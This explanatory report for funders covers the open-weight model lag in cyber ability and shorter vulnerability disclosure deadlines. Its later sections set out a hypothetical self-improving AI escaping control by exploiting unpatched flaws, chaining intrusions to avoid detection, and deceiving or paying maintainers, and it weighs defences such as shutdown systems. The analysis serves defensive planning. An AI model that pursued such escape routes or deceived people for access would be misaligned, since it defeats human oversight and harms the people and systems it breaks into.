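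Toner doubts that such restrictions can work for long, because the first model with a given ability is expensive to train but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until governments have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. She would therefore use the buffer to prepare, for example by training infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

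The buffer can be made longer in two ways. Developers can delay the release of open models, or researchers can predict a dangerous ability earlier. For slow kinds of funding, prediction matters more:

warning needed = time to build the defence − time before the ability spreads

If a federal grant takes 30 months to produce a working defence, and the ability spreads six months after a leading developer reaches it, the government has to decide on the grant 24 months before the developer reaches that ability. Delaying open models by another three months would only shorten this lead time to 21 months.

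Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index of ability.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems similar or slightly longer on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a Claude model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how these models would do against a well-protected company.

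Other estimates of the lag fall within the same range. The Decoder reports a 5.7-month estimate from Lyptus Research, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. That would make GLM-5.3 somewhat weaker than Lambert believes, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about five months before GLM-5.3's release.

All these estimates measure how old the abilities of today's open models are, but a funder needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. *How far behind are open models?* draws this distinction. A sudden advance can make the two numbers differ. For example, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, which might have given defenders an unusually long lead.

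SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that in July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep thought no open model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of that gap since then. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

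The end of a buffer need not be disastrous. Lambert argued that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up attacks without transforming them. He wrote this before the burst of serious flaws and hacks known as "Black October", and has since said he largely stands by it but is nervous. So far the trouble has mostly affected companies that run large digital products, so defences that arrive late still have some value because they can prevent later attacks.

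### The 30-day deadline

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before it publishes high- and critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 45-day limit for other flaws and applies the new limits to reports sent from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.

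Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its disclosure deadline more slowly, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left deadlines open-ended by default, on the grounds that complex bugs might need more time.

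Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives two examples from spring 2026. Security specialist Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it within six weeks. Linux distributions agreed to keep another flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

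Whether a shorter deadline makes users safer depends on how many maintainers can meet it. Suppose a patch would normally take two months, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw themselves. They then have a 19% chance of finding it before the patch, which falls to 10% if the deadline gets the patch out in one month. But if there is no patch after a month, every attacker can learn of the open flaw when it is published. With these numbers, the shorter deadline helps only if more than 90% of patches are ready in time. If attackers have a 30% chance each month, the threshold falls to 70%.

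The real thresholds are probably lower, because Anthropic can grant extensions and users who know about a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature. Still, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, so many would need help to meet a 30-day deadline.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports a divided response but quotes security researchers, not maintainers. One of them, Marcus Hutchins, warned that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Her figures are encouraging, but a few carefully checked reports from one team take a project much less work to handle than a flood of AI-generated ones.

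Maintainers had described the strain before Anthropic's announcement. In April, Lucas Holt, who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, objected to people publishing flaws while hobbyists were at their day jobs. "Not everyone is Red Hat or Apple," he wrote, and he asked finders to at least include a possible patch. Anthropic says it will include patches where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

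Even a well-known software project can run out of time to handle security reports. Security.NL's *Curl accepteert een maand lang geen meldingen van beveiligingslekken* reports that the data-transfer tool cURL refused new security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026 so that its developers could rest. If the project took another such break, a serious flaw reported at the start could become public before the break ended. Customers with paid support contracts kept their support throughout, which suggests that money can buy a faster response.

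In October cURL went further and asked people to report all low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but hopes that more people will help fix them. Over 90% of the reports cURL has received in recent years were below high severity, so the change leaves few for its developers to handle privately. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants other projects to do something similar.

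The new rule has limits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* explains that Anthropic will agree on separate timelines for critical infrastructure and other hard-to-update software. The rule also excludes findings that no person has reviewed, so it may not apply to many of the reports Anthropic sends without an outside check. Anthropic has let serious flaws stay unpublished after the old deadline, though it has now given the maintainers of that software a final 30 days.

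The main consequence for funders is that maintainers need funding arranged before a report arrives, because even the quickest contract in the table takes about two months. A fund would have to pay specialists in advance to be available to many projects, much as a town pays firefighters between fires. Anthropic gave 46 days' notice of the change, which is enough time to extend the contracts of people already doing this work but probably not to build a new team.

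### Against a system that improves itself

Some people want to harden society against an AI system that tries to escape human control and does the research that makes its next version more capable. Its abilities could grow much faster than those of today's models. Criminals with an open-weight model are months behind the best tools available to defenders, but this system would be the most capable model in existence. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans.

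The case for hardening is that even a very capable system would have to get in somehow. It would probably try the easiest route first, such as a known flaw in an unpatched server. If defenders have fixed that flaw, the system may have to break into several computers one after another, and each step is another chance for somebody to notice. Suppose each step carries a 20% risk of detection. A two-step attack would then have a 64% chance of going unnoticed, and a ten-step attack an 11% chance. Detection helps only if somebody can then act, for example by shutting down the computers the system runs on.

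Hardening also delays an attacker, but it delays an AI system that keeps improving by less. Suppose better defences double the work an attack needs, from three months to six at the system's starting speed. The defenders gain three months if that speed stays constant, but only about three weeks if it doubles every month.

However, the system may be too skilled for these obstacles to matter. If the risk of detection is 1% per step, an attack with ten steps has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The system might also use a route that nobody paid to close. For example, some flaws are in the design of computer chips. A software update may only partly fix them, and replacing the hardware can take years.

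The system could also act through people, by paying or deceiving an employee, or by being so useful that a company gives it the access it needs. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent two years gaining one maintainer's trust, but an AI system could try the same approach on thousands of maintainers at once, and patching their code would not stop it.

Both arguments are partly right, and which matters more depends largely on how fast AI systems improve. If a system spends months or years able to carry out simple attacks but unable to hide them, hardening gives its developer many chances to catch it. If it passes through that stage in a few days, money spent hardening the outside world will do little to stop an escape and would be better spent on containing the system.

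### What to buy either way

A funder who can't settle this question can start with defences that are worth having without any AI takeover.

| Purchase | Do crime or natural outbreaks justify it? | Value against a self-improving system |
|---|---|---|
| Patching widely used software | Yes, criminals use the same flaws | Closes cheap routes |
| Offline backups and manual controls | Yes, and they help after accidents | Limit the damage even after a break-in |
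| Two people's approval for large payments and code releases | Yes, it also prevents fraud | The system can't succeed by deceiving one person |
| Outbreak detection, air filters and adaptable vaccines | Yes | Also help against engineered diseases |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | No, the main reason is deliberate attack | Closes one route to a biological weapon |
| Monitoring and emergency shutdown inside AI companies | Only partly, by helping to prevent theft | Can stop an escape early |

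The case for many of these purchases is already strong, judging by the break-even estimates for medical countermeasures. Funders can therefore justify starting now without predicting when a dangerous ability will appear. If they wait until it does, infrastructure and vaccines will take too long to build.

The hardest purchases to judge are those that ordinary threats only partly justify. Suppose a $10 million programme would prevent $6 million in losses from crime. If an AI takeover would cause $100 trillion in losses, the programme would cover the other $4 million by reducing the probability of a takeover by one in 25 million. But nobody can measure such a small reduction, and the same calculation could justify almost any programme. A funder would do better to ask which specific route of attack the programme closes and have a skilled team test whether they can still use it.

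The case for monitoring and shutdown systems inside AI companies depends most on the danger from AI itself. These systems are also a poor use of public grants, because the companies own the computers and can afford the work. Requiring the companies by law to install them and let outsiders test them would put the cost on the businesses that create the risk.
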